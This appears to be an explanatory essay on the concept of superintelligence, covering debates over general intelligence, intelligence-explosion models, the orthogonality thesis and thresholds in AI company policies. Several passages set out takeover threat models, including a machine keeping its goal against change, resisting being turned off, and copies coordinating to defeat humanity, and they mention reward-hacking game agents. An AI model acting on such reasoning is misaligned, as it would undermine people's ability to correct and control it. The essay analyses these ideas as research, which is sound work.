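A single score also hides weaknesses, such as GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. Epoch's index can measure only abilities that have benchmarks. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 75. Ranking the models also doesn't show where people would fall among them. The models resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a person, and compared with people they still look like J.

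### The problems our world contains

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) makes a mathematical argument that no AI could be good at literally everything a computer can do. It uses the "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which show that no search method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems. Similar results apply to learning.

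If a light has flashed red, green, red, green, most people would guess that red comes next. But of all the logically possible sequences that start this way, half continue with red and half with green. Averaged over all of them, someone who bets on the pattern does no better than someone who tosses a coin or always bets against the pattern.

But almost all possible problems have no pattern. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a rule that assigns yes or no to each combination is a list of 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in a million such rules can be produced by a program even 21 bits shorter than the list itself. The rest are close to random noise, and the theorem gives each of them as much weight as the rare rule with a pattern. The real world has patterns. Dropped objects fall every time, and children resemble their parents. A learner that exploits such regularities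 does better here than one that ignores them, and does worse only in hypothetical universes.

The theorem also doesn't help the critics, because it applies to people too. Averaged over all possible problems, people learn no better than pigeons or coin tosses. Anyone who thinks that people learn better than pigeons is considering only the problems our world contains, and a machine could be better than people at those. The theorem does show that the idea of a learner that beats every other learner on every possible problem is incoherent, but none of the main definitions requires such a learner. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject it because no finite system could do well in all of them. But the definition doesn't require an agent to do well in all of them. Its formula gives any agent a score, however low, and most environments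 hardly affect that score.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each of them, which researchers call negative transfer. A machine that folds both proteins and laundry will therefore probably be worse at folding proteins than a machine built only for that. This may well be true, but a superintelligence only has to be better than the best human, even if a special-purpose machine is better still. In the table, D is worse than J at ability 1 but better than every person. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system can contain specialised parts and send each job to the right one.

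### Are people general?

In December 2025 a public dispute began over the word "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view the phrase is a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and people feel general only because they can't see what they are missing. He said "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to search through enough lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues later argued that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult.

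Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a brain is general because, in theory, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this respect it approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He added that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

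Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if they could handle more in theory. They have the stronger argument here. A person with a pencil and paper can work through any program by hand, but at one step a second, they would need about 32 years to match one second of a processor that performs a billion steps a second. An ability that would take several lifetimes to use does little to make a mind general in practice. Hassabis's historical examples are more convincing, because people actually did those things. Humans did not evolve to design aircraft, yet they did so, and no other animal has done anything comparable across so many fields.

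Even if LeCun is right, his argument shows at most that "general" is a misnomer. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and physicists kept using it after they learned to split atoms. Goldfeder and colleagues object that words matter when they name the goal of a field. That is reasonable advice about research goals, but a badly named machine may still be possible. And if people are as limited as LeCun thinks, a machine that exceeds them is easier to describe.

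Goldfeder and colleagues in fact describe one. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI, meaning a system that can adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It need not be good at everything at once, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. But a system that could outdo people at any task it took up would be close to machine D. Measuring that speed would again require weighting the tasks, because one system might learn chess in a minute and plumbing in a decade, and they don't define "useful".

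A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed a similar tension in LeCun's position. LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI, but he expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He objects to the word and doubts that language models will reach that level, but he evidently finds the idea of such a machine clear enough to predict one.

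### Which tasks, and how much of each?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system "general" means nothing until someone says which tasks it faces and how often. For a finite list of tasks, he measures generality as an average:

$$G_{\mu}(A) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, A)$$

- A is the system.
- τ is a task.
- μ(τ) is the probability that the system faces that task.
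- Π(τ, A) is how well A does at it, within a fixed budget of time, memory and computing power.

A system can pass the test for AGI if all the probability is on a task it does well, but fail if all the probability is on a task it does badly. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated distribution of tasks are "not false but undefined". He considers forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error for the same reason.

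His formula also shows where this relativity stops. The difference between machine D and the best human is

$$G_{\mu}(D) - G_{\mu}(H) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\bigl[\Pi(\tau, D) - \Pi(\tau, H)\bigr]$$

where H is the best human. If D is better at every task, every bracket is positive, and so is the total, for any choice of μ. A claim of dominance needs a list of tasks but does not need to say how often each one comes up. Majumdar's argument therefore counts heavily against the bare statement "this system is AGI" and much less against "this system is better than people at everything on this list". The fault he has found is a kind of vagueness, which speakers can remove by saying which tasks they mean.

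Some of his stronger claims are overstated. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. But if the test tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 2 per cent, about 3 per cent of the probability would have to shift onto tasks it can't do before it failed the test. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for a system that is already at the limit. He also argues that no program could decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The concept could still be perfectly clear, just as the meaning of "stop" is clear even though no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

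Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment instead of a selection of tasks, but its scores still depend on the choice of programming language. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a language under which it scores close to the maximum. Such languages are contrived, but there is no agreed principle for choosing the right one.

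Dominance can't rank agents across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently in some situation, one can always design an environment that leads to that situation and rewards only the first agent's choice, and another that rewards only the second's. To say that D is better than people at everything, one first has to exclude environments built purely to make it lose.

### A word that people argue over

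In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly even though nobody is confused. Aguilera Briones thinks that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. Calling a system intelligent is partly a way of praising it, the concept has many parts, and people revise it when new cases appear. Rival camps also know that others use the word differently. He leaves open whether the word meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the one that rivals recognise a shared model example.

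Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to values, and say it extends to the word "superintelligence". They compare intelligence with health and well-being, which also carry assumptions about what is desirable. They say that Legg and Hutter's formula, like some other definitions, presents choices about what is desirable as purely technical. This would explain why Astra's test results changed so few minds, since people can agree about every score and still disagree about which scores matter.

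It would not make the concept incoherent, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't claim it would. They say contested topics are not inherently a problem. One of their examples is privacy, where disagreement lets the concept adapt as technology changes, and judges regularly decide privacy cases. Differences in values also matter less when a system dominates. People who disagree about whether poetry is worth more than chess may rank J differently, but they will agree that D is ahead if they accept the same list of abilities.

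### Who lists the domains?

A reader of the Princeton blog saw the weakness in the baseball example, asking whether people have "as good a grip" on intelligence as they do on the component skills of a center fielder. They don't. Hendrycks and colleagues left touch off their list of abilities, so a machine could outperform everyone on that list and still be unable to tie a shoelace. Whether this undermines the machine's claim to greater intelligence depends on whether tying a shoelace counts as part of intelligence.

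The result also depends on how finely we divide the list. D scored 90 on ability 2, against a human record of 80. Suppose ability 2 is the average of two equally weighted skills. D might score 100 and 80 on them, and the best humans 75 and 85. D still has the higher average but is worse at the second skill, so it no longer dominates. Any domain broad enough to have a name, such as biology or persuasion, is also an average of narrower skills. If the list gets long enough, someone will be better than D at something on it.

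Bostrom deals with this by allowing exceptions in the phrase "virtually all domains of interest", but he doesn't say how many or which. Suppose a machine beats everyone in 195 of 200 domains. If the other five are skills like judging wine, most people would still call it superintelligent. But if one of the five is remembering what it did yesterday, the machine may fail at most long projects, even though the count is the same. Someone therefore has to decide which exceptions are harmless by weighting the domains by how much they matter, which the dominance criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

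Dominance gives the word "superintelligence" clear cases, though it doesn't make the word precise. A machine that far outdid the best humans at every item on every list that anyone has seriously proposed would be superintelligent by all the usual definitions. GPT-4 clearly was not. Many possible systems, like J, fall between the two, and informed people could disagree about them indefinitely. The word is therefore vague and contested, but something could satisfy it. A court enforcing the ban that Sanders and Casar propose could easily rule on D. To rule on J, it would need a law that listed the domains and the allowed exceptions.

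## Is there much room above the human level?

Machine D could be easy to define but impossible to build, like a perpetual-motion machine, or its lead over people could be too small to matter. Some critics argue that human minds are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. Others accept that greater intelligence is possible but doubt that machines would surpass us by very much or improve very quickly.

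### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* that an AGI could never understand anything that people can't. Like Hassabis, he treats the brain as a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. So a machine's hardware can beat ours only in speed and memory. Even if machines or aliens had a special module for concepts that we lack, Deutsch says, the module would only be computing something, and people could add a device to their brains that computed the same thing. He concludes that people and AGIs have "the same range". In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he also argues from this universality that AGI is possible.

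Deutsch expects no lasting gap in speed or memory either, because people could use the machines' hardware to improve their own thinking. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. He also asked how everyone could be a universal explainer when more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that most of them have the hardware but haven't acquired the right "software", much as an English speaker could learn Mandarin but may never want to badly enough.

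This answer protects the theory but removes most of its practical importance, because if two people with the same range can differ that much in what they actually do, a person and a machine can too.

Speed, copying and memory would give machines a large advantage even if they never had a thought beyond human range. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the leading AI companies will soon have "workforces" of hundreds of thousands of AI agents. If a company ran 100,000 copies of a system as good and as fast as one capable researcher, each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, against about 2,000 for a person with a full-time job. Together they would do about 440,000 person-years of work every year, or 4.4 million at ten times human speed. The results would not grow in proportion, because the copies would share the same blind spots and adding more of them would not make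 a month-long experiment finish sooner. Still, this would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's speed or collective sense, and Deutsch's argument doesn't rule it out.

### Chaos, hard problems and surroundings

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine could compute. At most, it can find more efficient ways to compute the rest.

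Chaos limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Computational complexity imposes a similar limit. For some problems, the work required by every known method doubles with each item added, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

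In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses limits of this kind to argue against the idea that a system could become superintelligent by rewriting itself. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. It can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or faster than its hardware allows, and it can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence. The remaining ways to improve are better hardware and better data, and it has to get both from the outside world.

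None of this shows that people are anywhere near the limits. Complexity results mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, while a delivery company can use a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest. Someone who can't predict the weather a month ahead can still check the sky each morning and change plans. And Benthall's argument applies to a system that can improve only its own code, whereas AI companies buy more chips and data every year.

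Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and even the cleverest people owe most of what they can do to language, books and tools. He thought an exceptional machine couldn't get far ahead of its civilisation, just as an exceptional brain can't. This is a good argument against a machine becoming superintelligent in isolation. But today's models learn from much of what civilisation has written and use its software. Surroundings also can't explain everything, since chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned much language.

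Where people have measured the margin above human performance, it is sometimes large. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's should score about ten times as much. The best programs are rated several hundred points above Carlsen's peak, although the comparison is rough because they earn those ratings mainly against other programs. Chess is a small closed world, so the mathematics of 2026 is better evidence. If the Riemann proof holds up, it was within human range in Deutsch's sense, because people can check it, but generations of mathematicians had failed to find it. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof doesn't measure what the machine could do alone. It does show that human mathematicians on their own had not reached the ceiling.

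### The intelligence explosion

Even a small lead could grow if machines used it to build better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) turned Good's remark into an argument with explicit steps. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

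1. People will build AI.
2. They will soon extend it to AI+, because they can improve most of the methods that could produce AI, such as machine learning.
3. AI+ will soon lead to AI++. If a machine is more intelligent than its makers, it can design a better machine than they could, and so a better one than itself. Its successor can do the same.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each step, in case a war intervenes or people or machines decide to stop. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity for his argument to work, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps produce systems with more of it, and other important abilities rise with it.

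The third step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

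Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in ability enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

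Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines of constant intelligence design faster chips and run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the infinite series would be over in four years. Hutter (2012) also distinguishes the two in *Can intelligence explode*. Physics would stop either explosion before infinity, but Chalmers sees no reason to think the limit is close to the human level.

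### Do diminishing returns stop it?

Thorstad thinks such growth would peter out long before then. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easy ones first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s the US drug regulator approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

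A toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose that capability depends on all the research done so far, and that AI does the research at a speed proportional to its capability:

$$C = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = C$$

- C is capability.
- R is the total amount of research done so far.
- dR/dt is the speed of research.
- r is the return to research. If r is 2, twice as much research gives four times the capability. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double capability.

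Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.71 times as long if r is 2 and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
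| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

So an explosion requires r to be above 1, and modest differences in r can change the timescale from three years to a millennium. With r at 2, capability would become infinite after about 41 months, so the model must break down before then. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated population growth in the same way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales grew explosively until about 2015, when the market was full.

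The model also shows a weakness in the argument from diminishing returns. Research gets less productive even when r is 2. The second unit of research quadruples capability, while the tenth raises it by only 23 per cent. Capability still explodes because the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates this. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. Roughly four doublings of research effort therefore produced about 21 doublings of transistors, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

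More transistors don't make researchers proportionately faster, however, and Thorstad's case is better here. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But how large an improvement looks depends on the scale. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected score relative to the same opponent's by ten. Chalmers concedes that a change of scale can make an intelligence explosion disappear. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much faster research goes when the AI improves.

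Bottlenecks are another problem. If AI made nine-tenths of the research process instantaneous and left the rest alone, the whole process would be only ten times faster. That limit is a serious obstacle to the superintelligence Thorstad has in mind, which is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, but a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

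### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2023, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company copied short pieces of code from chatbots. By 2025 coding agents were writing and editing whole files. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

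The share of work that AI does is not the same as a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what the loop would require if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. It sustains its own acceleration if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **Return to research.** They estimate this at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. In the long run, 15 per cent more effort gives algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient.
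- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, so algorithms that are 15 per cent more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about one point.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is the number nobody knows. To close the loop, one extra point on the index would have to add at least 15 per cent to research effort.

They roughly estimated the third number by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later said that a recent model made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold increase over the same 16 points. In the toy model, with capability measured as research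 speed, 9 per cent corresponds to an r of about 0.56, and each doubling would take about 1.7 times as long as the last. Actual progress need not slow like this, because the companies keep adding people and chips.

The true figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains on individual tasks also tend to be larger than gains across the whole research process, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

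But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. Both figures measure OpenAI's inputs rather than its results. In a more direct comparison by Anthropic, a model chose better than human researchers in 64 per cent of AI research decisions, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models.

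AI agents have had less impressive results when working by themselves. METR, which measures AI capabilities, tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to 10,000 dollars each, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers see AI taking only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

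Two of the economists behind the 15 per cent threshold, writing for METR (2026), listed several bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to slow and stop, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Such an acceleration might also be hard to notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one for epidemics, which compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, but this can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

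An acceleration might also not extend to most abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. Companies could then have systems that improve algorithms very quickly but are still mediocre at work where success is hard to measure. Such a system would resemble machine J more than machine D.

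## Does the case for risk depend on the concept?

A vague word does little harm to an argument as long as it means the same thing throughout. If its meaning changes, the argument can fail even though all its premises are true. For example, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" refers to weight in the first statement and to colour in the second.

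The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this mistake in the standard argument for AI risk. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake rather than as steps towards something else. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at producing paperclips but would not give it a reason to adopt a different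 final goal, and a capable enough version might turn the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also said that it is about which minds are logically possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal could still be very hard.

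### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more of it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, which presumably include ethics. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Bostrom says he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he does not list judging whether the end is worthwhile.

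The obvious repair is to use the same sense of intelligence in both premises, and Müller and Cannon consider each sense in turn. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people think about their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life, and a mind far better than ours at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

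If both refer to instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, already reaches its goal better than any human, and it threatens nobody because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a Go program could question its task like the general, its intelligence would no longer be merely instrumental. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would conclude "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances" but never "some things are more important than winning at Go".

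They think instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. One of them posted the paper on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes.

### Knowing and caring

The main reply is that a machine able to question its goal could still have no reason to change it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines the paperclip machine wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its mind, that standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal is nearly always better by that standard. It would have reason to switch if, for example, a stronger machine threatened to destroy it unless it did and promised a huge number of paperclips in return. All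 of this reasoning serves the machine's goal, so Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis concerns a machine's goals, not how well it reasons. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated by their conclusions. People are evidence that general intelligence restricts goals very little. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* pointed out that some people have devoted themselves to proving Fermat's Last Theorem and others to genocide.

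These replies show that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible if machines can have stable final goals. Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular here, because it assumes that they can. He thinks people are willing to change their goals because they are confused about what they want. A machine trained on human writing might be equally confused, and reflection could then change its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

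Objective moral truths might protect us, but Häggström says this would require that they exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, although parts of them are popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation or reason to do it.

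Dung thinks that even internalism would not protect anyone. An internalist who meets a moral philosopher with no moral feelings will say that the philosopher uses moral words without making real moral judgements, and would say the same of a machine that said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips. Morality might not favour people anyway. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only pleasure has value, in which case it might be right to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

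### Possible or likely?

A more serious weakness is that the orthogonality thesis does not show how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses proponents of defending the modest claim that hostile superintelligence is possible and then reasoning as if they had shown it to be likely. The criticism is fair when an argument relies on the thesis alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis for the smaller claim that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. This removes one reason for confidence that such a system would be safe, but the likelihood of bad goals depends on how developers build it.

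According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the paperclip story is "highly unrealistic" because intelligence and values develop together. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. But developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to reward. Dung points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding certain results, can make systems very good at pursuing almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether such training could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards can produce those abilities, the range of goals a superintelligence could have would be narrower.

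The first premise is also stronger than most proponents need. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that few people who worry about AI believe a superintelligence would definitely escape control, while nearly all believe it could. The reply from the paper's side was that the premise was intended to mean "definitely", but that "perhaps that is not required". With "could", the argument is that a very capable machine might escape control and might have goals that conflict with human survival. A risk is only a chance of harm, so this is enough for the conclusion, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

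A different definition of intelligence would not remove the danger. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. By that standard, a machine that planned and hacked better than everyone in order to make paperclips would not be superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous, because the danger depends on what the machine can do and what it is trying to achieve.

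### Naming the abilities

Proponents can therefore drop the word and list the abilities that worry them. Benthall, a critic, recommended doing this. He called Bostrom's definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" and focused instead on the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom lists: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He thought analysing narrower tasks would let researchers replace speculation with statistics and computer science. Hacking and manipulation, for example, depend partly on predicting how networks and people will behave. Benthall's own analysis led him to reject an intelligence explosion, but people who accept the idea can use the method just as well.

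A dangerous machine might not need all six. Dung, citing the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith among others, says that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it surpassed people in some strategically important domains. Machine J from the earlier table might then be dangerous, depending on what its one severe weakness was, even if people could not agree on whether it was superintelligent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several dangers that require far less than superintelligence. AI that was good at virology or hacking could help terrorists make a bioweapon or attack a power grid. AI that could find submarines in the open ocean would threaten nuclear deterrence, because some states rely on hidden submarines to strike back after an attack. AI that automated AI research could start a feedback loop that people fail to steer. These examples are much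 easier to assess than "1000x smarter", a phrase that the third author, Meta's Alexandr Wang, used later.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power advanced AI would give to whoever has it, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find it implausible that a machine would go rogue.

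This approach works better for abilities that researchers can easily test, such as breaking into a computer or designing a working protein. "Strategy" and "social manipulation" are nearly as vague as "intelligence", and an AI that wanted to take power from people would probably need both. The easily tested abilities also tend to support a narrower conclusion, as in RAND's pathogen scenario, where people stay in charge of the AI.

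### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. An employer could test for that by giving the system remote jobs. Karnofsky assumes that someone builds such a system in about 2036.

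His argument depends on the difference between the cost of training an AI model and the cost of running it, which he compares to the difference between what Microsoft spent on developing Windows and what it costs to run Windows on one computer. Once training is over, the developer can use the same hardware to run copies:

$$\text{copies for one year} = \frac{\text{computation used in training}}{\text{computation one copy uses in a year}}$$

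Suppose, purely for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. One copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the hardware could run about 317 million copies. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compares this with other groups:

- It is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.
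- It is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.
- It is about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so they could soon number in the billions. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry, even though they could not touch anything here.

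The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. In the illustration, a training run a thousand times smaller would leave enough hardware for only 317,000 copies. More recently, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that companies could run millions of copies on their training hardware, which he says matches the computing clusters projected by about 2027. He also expects each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it down. The exact number may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, which claims no special expertise, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on having so many copies.

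The argument does depend on the copies working together against people, which Karnofsky assumes so that he can ask who would win. One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would keep one another in check. He answers that this balance wouldn't help if the systems had more in common with each other than with their owners. But whether they would cooperate in that way is one of the main points in dispute, and a large population of systems with conflicting goals would not act as a single force. His numbers are an answer to the claim that only a godlike machine could be a threat, but they don't show that human-level machines would turn against people.

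### Thresholds in company policies and laws

AI companies already use lists of abilities to decide when they need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. One test for "Critical" self-improvement is whether AI can deliver a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

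Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had similar thresholds in 2025. A model would reach one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

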